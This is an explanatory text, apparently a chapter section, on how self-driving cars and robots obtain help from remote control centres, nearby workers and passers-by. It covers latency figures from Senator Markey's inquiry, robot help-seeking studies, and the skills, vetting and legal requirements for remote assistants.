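When the yard vehicle needs a person, that person may be at a desk in another city or across the yard. A control centre is a staffed site that answers requests from many systems. A nearby helper is a person or machine near the system when it asks, such as a yard worker, the occupant of an office or a stranger on the pavement. These helpers differ in how soon the system can reach them, what they can perceive, whether they can touch things, how much they depend on a network, and who is accountable for what they do. The table compares them on these five properties for the box in the factory yard, where the stranger is a lorry driver who has come to collect a load.

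| | Control centre | Yard worker | Visiting lorry driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach | Seconds, if an agent is free | Minutes, unless already close by | None if passing, otherwise unknown |
| Perception | Only what the vehicle's sensors transmit | Can walk round the box and open it | The same, without knowing what is normal in the yard |
| Touch | None | Can move the box | Can move it, perhaps without permission |
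| Network | Needs a working link | Radio or phone, or none within earshot | None |
| Accountability | The centre can log who answered | The employer knows the worker | Nobody may know who helped |

Asking the control centre first is usually faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the centre answers in 20 seconds and solves the problem in 70% of cases, while a worker takes five minutes to arrive and always solves it. Asking the centre first then takes 20 + 0.3 × 300 = 110 seconds on average, compared with 300 seconds for calling the worker immediately. The vehicle should ask the centre first as long as the centre's chance of solving the problem is above 20/300, or about 7%. If the vehicle already knows that someone has to lift the box, that chance is zero and it should call the worker directly.

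### What delay does to a remote helper

Latency is the delay between sending a signal and its arrival. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies about their remote assistance, including its latency. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures. The other five reported the following one-way delays, in milliseconds (ms). A dash means that his office published no figure.

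| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to helper, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

The companies reported these numbers themselves, and nothing indicates that they measured them the same way. Motional's figures differ by direction, probably because the vehicle sends video while the helper sends back only a short instruction.

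In remote driving, the helper sees each event late, and the command then takes time to reach the car. With Motional's figures, these two delays total 380 ms, not counting the helper's reaction time. A car at 50 km/h travels 5.3 metres in that time. With Waymo's overseas figure, the total is 500 ms, or 6.9 metres. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous.

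These distances are hypothetical, because the companies say their remote staff rarely or never drive the cars, and any remote driving is slow. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, at which it travels 2.2 metres in half a second. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some of Waymo's US staff can move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, though they had done so only in training. At that speed the car travels 45 centimetres in half a second, so a low speed limit can make up for a slow connection.

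A stopped car stays still while it waits for an answer. Waymo told Markey that advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds" of the request. If that means ten seconds, sending the question abroad adds 0.2 seconds for the round trip, or 2%. The scene can still change during the wait, but mostly while the helper is looking and thinking. A pedestrian walks about 14 metres in ten seconds but only 35 centimetres in 250 ms. Even with no network delay, the answer "the footpath is clear" may be wrong by the time it arrives, so the yard vehicle has to check the footpath again as it sets off.

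All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox added that its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality. This safeguard works when the vehicle can check the answer for itself, as it can with an empty footpath. It is weaker when the vehicle asks because it cannot tell from its own perception, as was presumably the case with the Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin.

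Senator Markey's office found no research or federal standard that identifies how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Several companies said that a vehicle that cannot reach its remote helper in time will usually pull over and stop. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can get to the roadside without the advice it was waiting for. A yard vehicle stuck between two rows of steel containers might have neither a signal nor room to pull over, and would then depend on someone within earshot.

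### Whether the control centre may be abroad

Waymo runs four remote assistance centres, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines. Half of its remote assistance staff work abroad, and none of the other six companies uses overseas staff. Markey objects that distance adds delay and raises the risk of interruption, that foreign laws may govern the centres' cybersecurity and data protection, and that the overseas agents don't need a US driving licence. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the Transportation Department to investigate the Philippine operation, citing road safety, situational awareness and national security.

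Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) replies that its agents do not drive or continuously monitor cars. They answer specific questions from the car, which can reject their advice. A team based only in the United States handles more complex work, such as coordinating with emergency responders after a crash. Waymo also told Senator Markey that network infrastructure affects delay more than physical distance does. His office answered that Waymo's delay is two-thirds higher for overseas agents.

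A rough calculation supports part of each argument. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the Philippines are about 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco. A signal therefore needs at least 55 ms to cover the distance, compared with 5 to 15 ms from Arizona or Michigan. Distance accounts for at least 40 of the extra 100 ms, so Markey is right that it adds delay. But up to 195 of the 250 ms come from something else, such as video processing, network equipment or indirect cable routes, which fits Waymo's claim about infrastructure. Neither part of the delay matters much for a question from a stopped car.

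The objection about accountability is stronger. If an agent's answer contributes to a crash, US investigators can question someone in Michigan more easily than someone in the Philippines. Waymo's distinction between advice and control does not solve this problem, because a car may follow bad advice. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent in the Austin case outdated information, but offers no evidence that it did. A 250 ms delay could explain the answer only if the bus's lights had started flashing within that time, and an agent in the United States could have made the same mistake.

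Public accountability is also weak for domestic centres. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff help their vehicles, so outsiders cannot judge how much the cars depend on remote centres, whether domestic or foreign.

### Finding someone inside a building

A robot with no arms needs someone nearby to press a lift button, because a remote control centre can't do it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had this problem with CoBot, a wheeled robot that carried objects and messages around an office building. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through a Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes early work in which the robot accompanied visitors, and examines the trade-offs of a relationship in which the robot and the visitor help each other. Rosenthal and Veloso, working with Anind Dey, later showed that office workers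 were willing to leave their desks to move chairs out of a robot's way. The yard vehicle would make a similar request about the box.

*Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) compared two ways for a robot to get help with a lift. It could wait there for someone who was going to use the lift anyway, or fetch a person from an office. Rosenthal and Veloso first surveyed 50 people. When someone might be at the lift, respondents chose it as the first place to look for help 60% of the time. For a request to make coffee, they chose the kitchen 80% of the time. Most were willing to walk up to 15 metres to help. Their willingness to help again depended partly on how often and how recently the robot had asked them. It also depended on whether the trip had been necessary. After helping at an empty lift, 69% would help again within eight hours, compared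 with 47% if they had found someone there who could have pressed the button.

Rosenthal and Veloso turned these answers into a cost for each office. In simplified form:

expected cost = travel to the office + chance of help × walk back together + chance of no help × cost of failure

The chance of help is the chance that someone is in multiplied by the chance that this person agrees. A full calculation also includes the interruption, the annoyance of an unnecessary trip and the risk that the person does not know how to help. In an invented example, failure adds ten minutes. Office A is one minute away, with a 50% chance that someone is in and an 80% chance that they agree, so the chance of help is 40% and the expected time is 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.4 minutes. Office B is two minutes away, but both chances are 90%. This gives an 81% chance of help and an expected time of 5.5 minutes, so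 the robot should go to Office B even though it is farther away.

The robot also needs to know when to stop waiting for help at the lift and go to fetch someone. Rosenthal and Veloso borrowed a rule from the ski rental problem, in which a skier does not know how many days she will ski. If she rents until she has spent the price of a pair of skis and then buys, she never pays more than about twice what she would have paid had she known the number of days. Similarly, if fetching someone from an office takes three minutes, the robot waits three minutes before going. At worst, it takes twice as long as if it had gone straight there.

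In simulations with 28 offices, a robot that only waited for someone to help took an average of five minutes to find help on one floor and ten on another. A robot that always went to an office almost always found help in under three minutes but interrupted someone every time. A robot that combined the two methods took longer than the second robot but less time than the first, and it made half as many office visits as the second on the busier floor and 20% fewer on the other.

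The trials with the real robot also showed how novelty can distort results. In the first phase, CoBot only waited at the lift for help. It completed 66 tasks that involved changing floors and waited one minute on average, although people normally used the lift every five to ten minutes. Some people had been following the robot out of curiosity. By the second phase, when the combined method was in use, the novelty had worn off and CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds before leaving to find someone. Any short trial of nearby help will probably overstate how willing people will be to help a year later.

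A factory yard is more like this building than like a street. The employer knows who is on shift, the same workers meet the vehicle every day, and the vehicle can record whom it last interrupted. CoBot could also use occupancy sensors in every office. The yard vehicle would need something similar, such as the positions of workers' radios, so finding a nearby helper would also depend on a network.

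### Asking strangers in the street

On a public street, the system has no list of helpers. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* argues for asking anyway, since a supervisor may be absent when an obstacle blocks a robot, while passers-by could help at once. Weiss, Igelsböck and colleagues (2010), in *Robots asking for directions*, tested the idea with a robot that had no map or satellite positioning. It stopped passers-by and asked the way. They answered by pointing and by marking the goal on a still image on the robot's touch screen, and the robot found its way using only these directions. The researchers also reported high public acceptance. But this was a field trial of an unusual machine, so curiosity may have helped, as it did with CoBot.

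Later field studies show more mixed results. In *I Can't Help Myself!* (Liang, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), a robot also asked strangers for directions and received valuable and sometimes unexpected information. A local person can mention something the designers never thought to ask about, but the robot then has to make sense of it.

Getting a passer-by to stop can be difficult. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, built a remotely controlled robot that looked like a delivery robot. Over nine days in three places, they staged situations in which an ambiguous obstacle blocked its path. They avoided spoken requests because people in earlier laboratory work had considered them impolite. Instead, two lenses flipped open when the robot was stuck. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw an image with the obstacle highlighted and a request for help, and could answer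 by speaking.

Most people walked past the robot. The researchers added a flagpole that waved and pointed at people, but this did not significantly increase engagement. They then tried a two-note beep. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) had proposed similarly playful ways of seeking help. Such methods impose little on strangers, which also makes them easy to miss. They may suit a robot that can wait for help, but not one that is blocking an ambulance.

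Commercial delivery robots already receive help that they have not asked for. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) followed robots for a week in each of two districts of Seoul. The robots rarely moved aside. They sounded a car horn or played the recorded sentence in the title, and pedestrians consistently had to make way. In the busier district, people hurried past and almost nobody took an interest in the knee-high robots. An employee of the robot company watched the robots there from a distance. In the quieter district, people often stopped to look. A robot's chance of finding a willing stranger therefore depends on where it breaks down, and even a busy street may have nobody willing to help.

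Other robots have depended on people's goodwill. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, describes earlier work in Tallinn, where passers-by helped delivery robots stuck in snow. The Tallinn researchers attributed some of this help to the robots' cuteness, which a yard vehicle the size of a forklift could not count on.

### A robotaxi with an open door

Passengers sometimes get out of a Waymo car without closing the door properly. The car is not allowed to drive with a door open, and it cannot close the door itself. A remote agent may know what is wrong, but someone at the car has to push the door shut. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, drawing on a Washington Post investigation, describes two ways the company finds that person.

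The car can play a message through a loudspeaker asking anyone nearby to close the door. This costs almost nothing and takes seconds if someone hears it and agrees. Waymo does not know who helped, so it cannot easily pay them. The message does not work on an empty street at night because nobody is there to hear it.

Waymo can also pay a tow truck driver more than $20 through an app called Honk. This driver has accepted the job and will come at night, but Waymo does not share the exact location of its stuck cars. One operator said that crews can spend ten minutes to an hour looking for the vehicle. Closing the door takes seconds, so most of the time is spent searching. A $20 fee works out to $120 an hour if the job takes ten minutes, but only $20 an hour, before fuel, if it takes an hour. Sharing the exact position would reduce the delay and the risk that drivers refuse such jobs.

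Under the CoBot rule, if each minute of delay costs $2 (an invented figure), the car should keep asking passers-by over its loudspeaker for ten minutes before Waymo pays $20 for a driver. A company that counts only lost fares may choose $2, but a city would also count the time of everyone stuck behind the car and want the driver sent almost immediately. Since the driver needs time to arrive, Waymo could also order one at once and keep playing the message, cancelling if a passer-by closes the door first. Jalopnik suggests future cars may have doors that close themselves, which would remove the need to ask.

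### Control centres that send someone

The paid door-closer is one example of a mixed arrangement, in which a remote agent identifies the problem and a local person deals with it. Such an arrangement can place a heavy burden on other people when passengers fall asleep. The Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a Waymo passenger who woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. A remote agent, who could not shake him awake as a taxi driver would have, had repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers and then called the emergency services.

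Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. A commander in the local ambulance service said that only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital, which would be about three of the 99. Calling is still the better choice if failing to call for a passenger who needs hospital treatment is more than about 33 times as bad as sending a crew. However, the company makes the call and the city pays for the crew. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, argues that when someone else takes on the responsibility, the company loses much of its incentive to solve the problem.

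Austin's dispatchers treat a case as a possible heart attack if the remote agent cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing. A sensor that detected breathing might reduce emergency calls, because the company could send its own local worker to many sleeping passengers instead. Whoever arrives has to know how to open the vehicle. The fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants all companies to use the same procedures, because crews on a four-minute response have no time to look up each model.

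Remote agents can also call in people the passengers do not want. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police while two 15-year-olds inside were allegedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns out of it. Interior cameras help an agent notice a medical emergency, but they also let the company watch passengers and report them. Remote staff therefore need rules on when they may look inside and whom they may call.

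Robots can also set up the connection to a distant helper themselves. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes teams of robots that explore caves and buildings without a working network. Each robot can exchange data only over short distances, so the robots meet at agreed places to share maps, and one of them regularly returns to the human operator with news and any help requests. The operator needs a live connection to answer a request, so the robots form a relay chain. The software finds the shortest path between the operator and the robot that needs help. Starting from that robot, it places the first relay at the farthest point on the path with a reliable signal, then repeats the step from there until it reaches the operator. The other robots continue exploring.

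In a simulated cave with eight robots and a radio range of five metres, the average time from finding a problem to solving it was 304 seconds when robots relayed the requests to the operator. When the operator walked to each request instead, the average was 424 seconds and the whole mission took almost twice as long. An operator who stayed in one place could deal with only 60% of the requests, because the relay chain could not cover the whole cave. With one robot needing help and seven acting as relays, the chain had eight links of five metres and reached at most 40 metres, while the cave measured 65 by 57 metres. The best results came from combining the relay chain with an operator who could move.

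The researchers also tested three real robots in an office. Through the chain, the operator drove the robot at the far end and used it to push open a door. Remote help can therefore include physical work if a machine at the scene can do it. In the factory yard, someone at the control centre could direct a forklift robot to move the box, if the box is not too heavy or fragile for it.

### What a system may ask of strangers, and how far to trust them

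Yard workers are paid to keep the yard running, and the occupants of CoBot's building at least shared it with the robot, but a passer-by has not agreed to anything. Yu and colleagues therefore call bystanders "non-obligated" and discuss the concern that helping commercial robots is invisible labour, work that benefits a company without payment or recognition. They also note that such encounters can have social and emotional value, and see a chance to improve public acceptance of robots. Someone who frees a small robot from the snow may enjoy it and expect nothing in return. This is a good reason to let strangers help, but it does not justify a company designing its service to depend on them.

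A request to a stranger is fair if it is small and safe and the stranger can refuse without suffering. Asking a passer-by to close a car door from the pavement is fair if the car is parked. If the car is blocking a lane, the driver behind it can refuse only by staying stuck, so even a polite request puts some pressure on them. If the open door faces moving traffic, the car should not ask a passer-by to step into the road. The operator should also not use free help to avoid fixing a common fault.

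Robots can also ask the same person too often. CoBot could keep track of whom it had asked, but a street robot usually cannot and should not, since it would have to recognize strangers. Even if each robot in a fleet asks for help only once a week, a shopkeeper on a busy corner could be asked every day. The operator can avoid this without identifying anyone by limiting requests per location instead of per robot.

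How far a system should trust a stranger depends on whether it can check the result. A door sensor shows whether someone has closed the door, so the helper's identity hardly matters. Directions are harder to verify in advance, but a robot can ask two people. Suppose each passer-by is right 80% of the time about whether to turn left or right. If two people answer independently and agree, they are right about 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). Agreement is weaker evidence if the two are friends standing together, who may share the same mistake, or if they have coordinated their answers to steal the cargo.

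Permission needs a stricter rule than factual information. If the lorry driver in the factory yard says that the box is empty, the vehicle can test this with a gentle push. If he says that the vehicle may cross the footpath, it cannot test whether he has the authority to allow this, so it should ask the control centre or the safety manager. If a stranger shouts at the vehicle to stop, however, it should stop first and check afterwards, because stopping usually does little harm. Pranksters could exploit this to hold it up.

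Asking for physical help also gives a stranger access to the machine. Cheon and Shin saw people in Seoul handle the robots freely, fiddle with their antennas and open the food compartments of those parked outside restaurants. A delivery robot that asks someone to push it out of the snow should therefore lock its cargo and hold its wheels still until that person steps away.

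## What skills and authority the helper needs

A lorry driver collecting a load could see the box better than anyone in the control centre, but he had no authority to let the vehicle cross the footpath. Helpers can also give bad answers because they do not know the place, do not understand the machine, or are too tired to look properly. Asking only for a "qualified" helper does not specify which of these problems the qualification should prevent.

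### Four separate requirements

A helper needs domain knowledge, system knowledge, fitness and authority. Domain knowledge means knowing the traffic rules on a public road, and knowing who uses the footpath and when in the yard. System knowledge means knowing what the machine tends to misread and what it will do with an answer. A fit helper is alert and not overloaded when the request arrives. Authority is the right to make the decision on behalf of whoever is accountable for the result.

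Suppose the yard vehicle asks at 1:55 p.m. whether it may cross the solid line and pass the box on the footpath. The early shift ends at 2 p.m., and the path then fills with people. A wire fence runs along the path, and the vehicle's sensors tend to miss people behind such fences. Each of these four helpers meets only one requirement.

| Helper | Requirement met | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift driver at the end of a double shift | Domain knowledge | Knows about the shift change but is too tired to notice the time |
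| Sensor engineer, at home with a fever | System knowledge | Warns about the fence but has never heard of the shift change |
| New control centre agent, well rested | Fitness | Looks carefully, sees an empty path and says yes |
| Plant director, in a budget meeting | Authority | Says yes without opening the picture |

Only the director can give valid permission, and the director knows least about the scene.

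Some requests require less of the helper. A helper asked whether the box is empty mainly has to look properly, and a wrong guess does little harm if the vehicle then pushes gently. A request to use the footpath and a coding agent's request to delete an old database both call for all four requirements. A colleague may know the program well without knowing that the company has to keep those records, or may know this but have no authority to decide.

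Perfecting one requirement is not enough. As a rough calculation, suppose a permission is sound only if the helper meets all four requirements, and that helpers meet each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. They then meet all four only 81% of the time. Perfecting one requirement raises this to 86%, while raising each to 98% gives 92%. The requirements are not independent in practice, since a tired person also forgets rules, but an employer that checks driving records thoroughly and ignores fatigue will still gain little.

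Helpers learn about the road and about the system in different ways. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote assistants. They had commercial driving licences and already knew the road, so they mainly had to learn the new tools. System knowledge goes out of date sooner, because developers keep changing the software. Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter that it gives its remote staff extra training whenever it updates their tools or when its robotaxis start to serve new areas.

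### How Waymo matches requests to people

In February 2026 Waymo described two tiers of remote staff. General agents do tasks ranging from checking whether a cabin is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The most senior agents form the US-based Event Response Team, which responds to collisions, talks to police and passengers, collects data for reports to regulators and arranges towing. The agent in Michigan who contacted the emergency services after the Santa Monica crash was doing this kind of work.

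The division makes sense because the two jobs require different knowledge. A general agent only has to answer the car's question, while a member of the response team deals with people who ask their own questions and with events that have legal consequences.

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its cars request help in ambiguous scenes, sometimes even when they could confidently proceed. Software assigns each request to an available agent who has passed a certification test for that type of request. Agents can use only the tools their certificates cover, and they have no access to the systems that enforce this limit. After answering, an agent becomes available for other requests. According to Waymo, in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question itself before an answer arrives.

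Fong and colleagues' early robot used a simpler version of this, labeling each question with the expertise needed to answer it well. Waymo's version also enforces a limit on authority without relying on agents to remember a written rule, because an agent without the right certificate cannot open the tool.

This matching can go wrong if the request has the wrong label. Suppose a car brushes against a cyclist without detecting it, then requests a path around a stopped van. The request goes to an agent certified to suggest paths, who has to recognize the collision and escalate the request to someone with more skill or authority. General agents therefore need to know enough about the senior team's work to recognize which cases to escalate. Motional keeps supervisors on site with its agents to be available for escalations.

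### What the vetting can establish

Waymo checks its remote agents in several ways before and after hiring them. The middle column lists the rules from Waymo's letter, and the right-hand column gives the most that each check can establish.

| Check | Waymo's rule | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid throughout employment; a Philippine licence for staff there | The agent once passed a driving test |
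| Driving history | At least five years with a clean record | Past care at the wheel |
| Criminal background | Check before hiring | No known reason to distrust the agent |
| Drugs and alcohol | Tests on hiring and on suspicion; random tests for 45% of agents every three months | Sobriety at the time of the test |
| Colour vision | Assessment before hiring | The agent can tell a red light from a green one |
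| Spatial recognition | Assessment before hiring | The agent can judge shapes and positions |
| English, for staff in the Philippines | Level B2, or upper intermediate | The agent can follow instructions and training |
| Certification | A test for each type of request, with retraining every six months | The agent can use the tool on practised cases |

Most of these checks screen out unsuitable people but do not show that someone will answer well. The certification tests most closely resemble the job, especially because Waymo's training includes simulations that play back real events. Colour vision and spatial recognition matter because an agent may have to spot a flashing red light in a video image or judge whether a car fits through a gap.

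The random tests reach most agents within a year. If Waymo selects 45% of agents independently each quarter, an agent's chance of not being tested all year is 0.55⁴, or about 9%. However, the tests don't detect exhaustion in sober agents.

### Fitness during a shift

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built a prototype workstation to study what remote assistance demands of people. In DLR's *Teleoperation steps in when an autonomous vehicle does not know* (2022), researcher Michael Oehl explains that operators have to react quickly even after a long time with nothing happening. Like train drivers and flight controllers, they should have neither too much nor too little to do.

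Companies differ widely in how long their helpers work. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts. Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours a day at their workstations and work at most five days a week. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. None of the three published error rates by hour of shift, which would show whether helpers make more mistakes late in a long shift.

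May Mobility also asks agents before each shift whether they feel well rested and sober, and a manager assesses them. Such questions help only if agents can honestly answer "no" without being penalized. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report fatigue. At Waymo, a tired agent can log out, and the software stops assigning them requests.

Waymo's other incentives may conflict. It measures agents on the accuracy and speed of their answers, and a tired agent can answer faster by looking less carefully. It also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent completes remedial training. This keeps someone with a dangerous gap in their knowledge away from live cars, but it could also make agents reluctant to report errors that nobody else has noticed. Interiano describes a different approach at Aurora, where investigating a mistake may lead the company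 to change its tools or procedures.

A control centre could also consider fatigue when assigning requests. In the earlier yard example, a human helper was wrong 2% of the time and the expected loss was 5 units. If long hours double the error rate, the expected loss rises to 7 units. It would then be worth accepting up to 2 extra units of delay or wages to reach an equally skilled helper who has just started a shift.

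### Whether a driving licence measures the right skill

Markey's office found that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies where a substantial share of remote assistants have no US driving licence. Its staff in the Philippines need a Philippine licence instead. Tesla requires its assistants to have held a US licence for at least three years, and Aurora requires at least five years of driving history.

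The senator's office argues that anyone who influences how a car behaves on American roads should have shown that they know American road rules. A foreign licence does not show this, because the rules almost certainly differ. An agent who has never seen a school bus with flashing red lights may not know that traffic has to stop for it. The office asks whether the agent in the Austin case had a US licence, but does not have the answer.

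Waymo replies that its agents never drive the cars, that it trains overseas staff in local road rules, and that they have to pass a test for each task. The Reason Foundation, a think tank, criticises an early version of a California bill in its testimony, *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. It objects that the bill would impose the same rules on remote drivers and remote assistants although their tasks differ vastly, and it calls a California licence requirement arbitrary.

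Some parts of a driving test are more relevant to this dispute than others. The written part covers road rules, which an agent needs to know to say whether a car may pass a stopped bus. The eyesight check is also relevant, though Waymo's own assessments partly duplicate it. The practical part tests steering, braking and watching the mirrors. An agent who picks a path on a screen does none of these, although driving experience may help them predict what other drivers will do.

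A driving test does not assess many of the skills a remote agent needs, such as interpreting a scene from several camera images within seconds, recognizing what the car has misread, and admitting when the images are too unclear to give an answer.

Markey's office mentions in a footnote that a few of Motional's remote assistants have no driving licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one, and it regards this as markedly different from Waymo's policy. The distinction is reasonable if the aim is to ensure that assistants know the rules, since a disabled American may know them well. But in drawing it, the office also concedes that someone can do the job without having passed a practical driving test. The office should therefore insist on knowledge of the rules, which a written exam can test without requiring a licence.

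American states issue their own licences and set many of their own traffic rules, so an agent in Michigan who helps a car in Texas may have passed an exam on the wrong state's rules. An agent with a US licence probably still knows Texas's rules better than one with a Philippine licence. A direct solution would be to test all agents on the rules of each place where they help cars.

Licences also serve a purpose unrelated to skill. Interiano explains that requiring a licence lets Aurora check applicants' driving records and reject people with serious offences. This is a good reason for an employer to require one, but it does not show that licensed people give better answers.

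The case for requiring a driving licence is stronger when the helper drives the car remotely. Tesla's staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort, and the company trains them behind the wheel as well as in the classroom. Someone who steers and brakes needs to know how a car responds, even if a video screen conveys speed less well than a windscreen.

### What the law requires

Legislators have chosen differently among the four requirements. Germany gives the most explicit role to one person. Its Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, allows Level 4 vehicles to drive themselves in defined areas if a technical supervisor is available. The vehicle can propose a manoeuvre that it may not carry out on its own, and the supervisor can approve the manoeuvre or switch the vehicle off. DLR gives the example of a double-parked van.

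As first adopted, the German ordinance of 2022 added a requirement that anyone doing this work have a driving licence and an engineering degree or comparable technical qualification. This puts more weight on system knowledge than the American debate does, but only indirectly. An engineer who studied aircraft, for example, would still have to learn from the manufacturer which perception errors a particular shuttle bus makes.

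The EU AI Act states the requirements more directly but does not prescribe a certificate. Under Article 14, developers have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, organizations that use such systems have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These articles cover three of the four requirements quite well. They are less explicit about fitness, though someone who falls asleep on duty can hardly provide effective oversight.

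These duties have been postponed and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They will have little direct effect on robotaxis, because the Act leaves road vehicles largely to the separate rules under which the EU approves them for sale. They matter more for other high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. An employer that sends doubtful applications to a junior clerk who may not overrule the software would not meet the requirement for authority, however well it had trained the clerk.

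California has gone furthest in regulating remote staff directly. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, that set licensing standards for remote staff and training and permit requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Some rules took effect immediately, and the department is phasing in others.

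An earlier version of Senate Bill 1246, a separate state law, required both remote assistants and remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a California licence of the right class for the vehicle, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That would have ruled out Waymo's staff in the Philippines. In the later version that CalMatters summarizes, the location and licence rules apply to remote drivers, who need a licence that is valid in California but not necessarily issued there. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), and most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028.

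The law therefore requires a licence only for driving a car remotely, where the argument for one is stronger than it is for advising the car. Requiring the right class of licence also makes sense, since someone who steers a heavy lorry from a distance should know how it behaves. This part of the law doesn't cover Waymo's overseas assistants as long as they only give advice, but the department's standards for assistants still apply to them.

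SB 1246 will require companies to send a local technician when, for example, a crash or breakdown leaves a vehicle blocking traffic. The technician must be able to work with emergency officials and move the vehicle by hand or tow it. These abilities are easier to check than whether a licence makes someone good at answering questions.

The United States has no comparable federal standard. Senator Markey's office announced that he would soon introduce a bill on latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote assistants. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he also asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the industry's practices. It is unclear whether he had introduced the bill by late 2026.

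Cities may add their own rules. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised proposal in Washington, DC, from November 2026, not yet adopted, that would let the city's taxi regulator limit remote operators' hours and require them to hold driving licences. The limit on hours would address fitness, which most of the other rules leave to employers.

### Rare requests and fading skills

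As autonomous systems improve, they need less help, so their helpers get less practice. According to Motional's letter, for example, about 90% of its cars' requests in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, such as the box in the yard. After the cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding things, that share fell to about 6%.

Motional did not publish the number of requests, but suppose its cars used to send 90 requests about obstacles and 10 about other things over a certain distance. If they still send the 10 others and obstacles now make up 6% of the total, they send fewer than one obstacle request over the same distance. An agent who once practised handling obstacles every day would now hardly ever do so, and the obstacles that the cars still need help with are probably the hardest ones.

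The problem is worst for emergencies. Suppose an agent answers 60 requests per shift and works 200 shifts a year, or 12,000 requests a year. A type of request that occurs once in 10,000 will reach that agent about once a year. If better software makes it ten times rarer while the agent's total stays the same, the agent will see it about once every eight years. Retraining twice a year then gives the agent far more practice than the job does, as long as it covers this type of request.

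Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane is an extreme case. When the company wrote to Markey, agents had used it only in training. The first agent to use it on a real trip will have to rely entirely on their memory of that training while traffic passes at high speed.

Companies can use past requests to train agents. At May Mobility, if a review finds that an agent could have handled a request better, staff build a training simulation of the event. Tesla's agents rehearse real cases before a team leader approves them to do live work. A control centre could also give agents old or invented requests during quiet periods. This would let them practise skills they rarely need and relieve the boredom that Oehl warns about, as long as the software withdraws the exercise as soon as a real request arrives.

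It is unclear from what the companies have published how often such practice is necessary. Motional trains new agents for about 60 days, while May Mobility gives them a course of several days, then simulations and supervised work with real vehicles. Waymo retrains everyone every six months. None of the seven letters to Markey contains measurements of how quickly agents forget a procedure, so six months may be too long for some tasks and needlessly short for others. Agents who check cabins all day hardly need to rehearse that task, but agents who may have to move a car off a motorway should probably practise doing so more often.

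### Whether qualifications lead to better answers

The companies' letters describe licences, years of driving, degrees and courses, but contain no data on whether people with these qualifications give better answers or make fewer mistakes. May Mobility, for example, prefers applicants with a relevant degree but does not report whether graduates do better. The claim by Markey's office that assistants without US licences create an "unprecedented safety risk" is based on an argument about road rules, not a comparison of error rates. Waymo also gives no such comparison to support its assurance that its overseas staff are well prepared.

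Waymo commissioned an outside audit in 2025. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, visited one of Waymo's remote assistance sites for several days and confirmed that the company's policies and practices followed the AVSC's best practice. The audit is evidence that Waymo trains its agents as it claims to, but it doesn't show how often the trained agents are right.

Waymo has large groups of agents with each kind of licence, so it could investigate the licence question by giving both groups the same recorded scenes. Some scenes should have "I can't tell" as the right answer, and reviewers should mark the answers without knowing who gave them. Waymo already logs every interaction and scores agents on correctness, but comparing the groups' overall error rates would be misleading because the senior team in the United States handles the hardest cases. To distinguish an error rate of 2%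 from one of 3% with the usual statistical thresholds, the company would need about 3,800 answers from each group, and more if a few agents supplied most of them. At 60 answers per shift, that is about 63 shifts of work for each group.

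## What information the system should send

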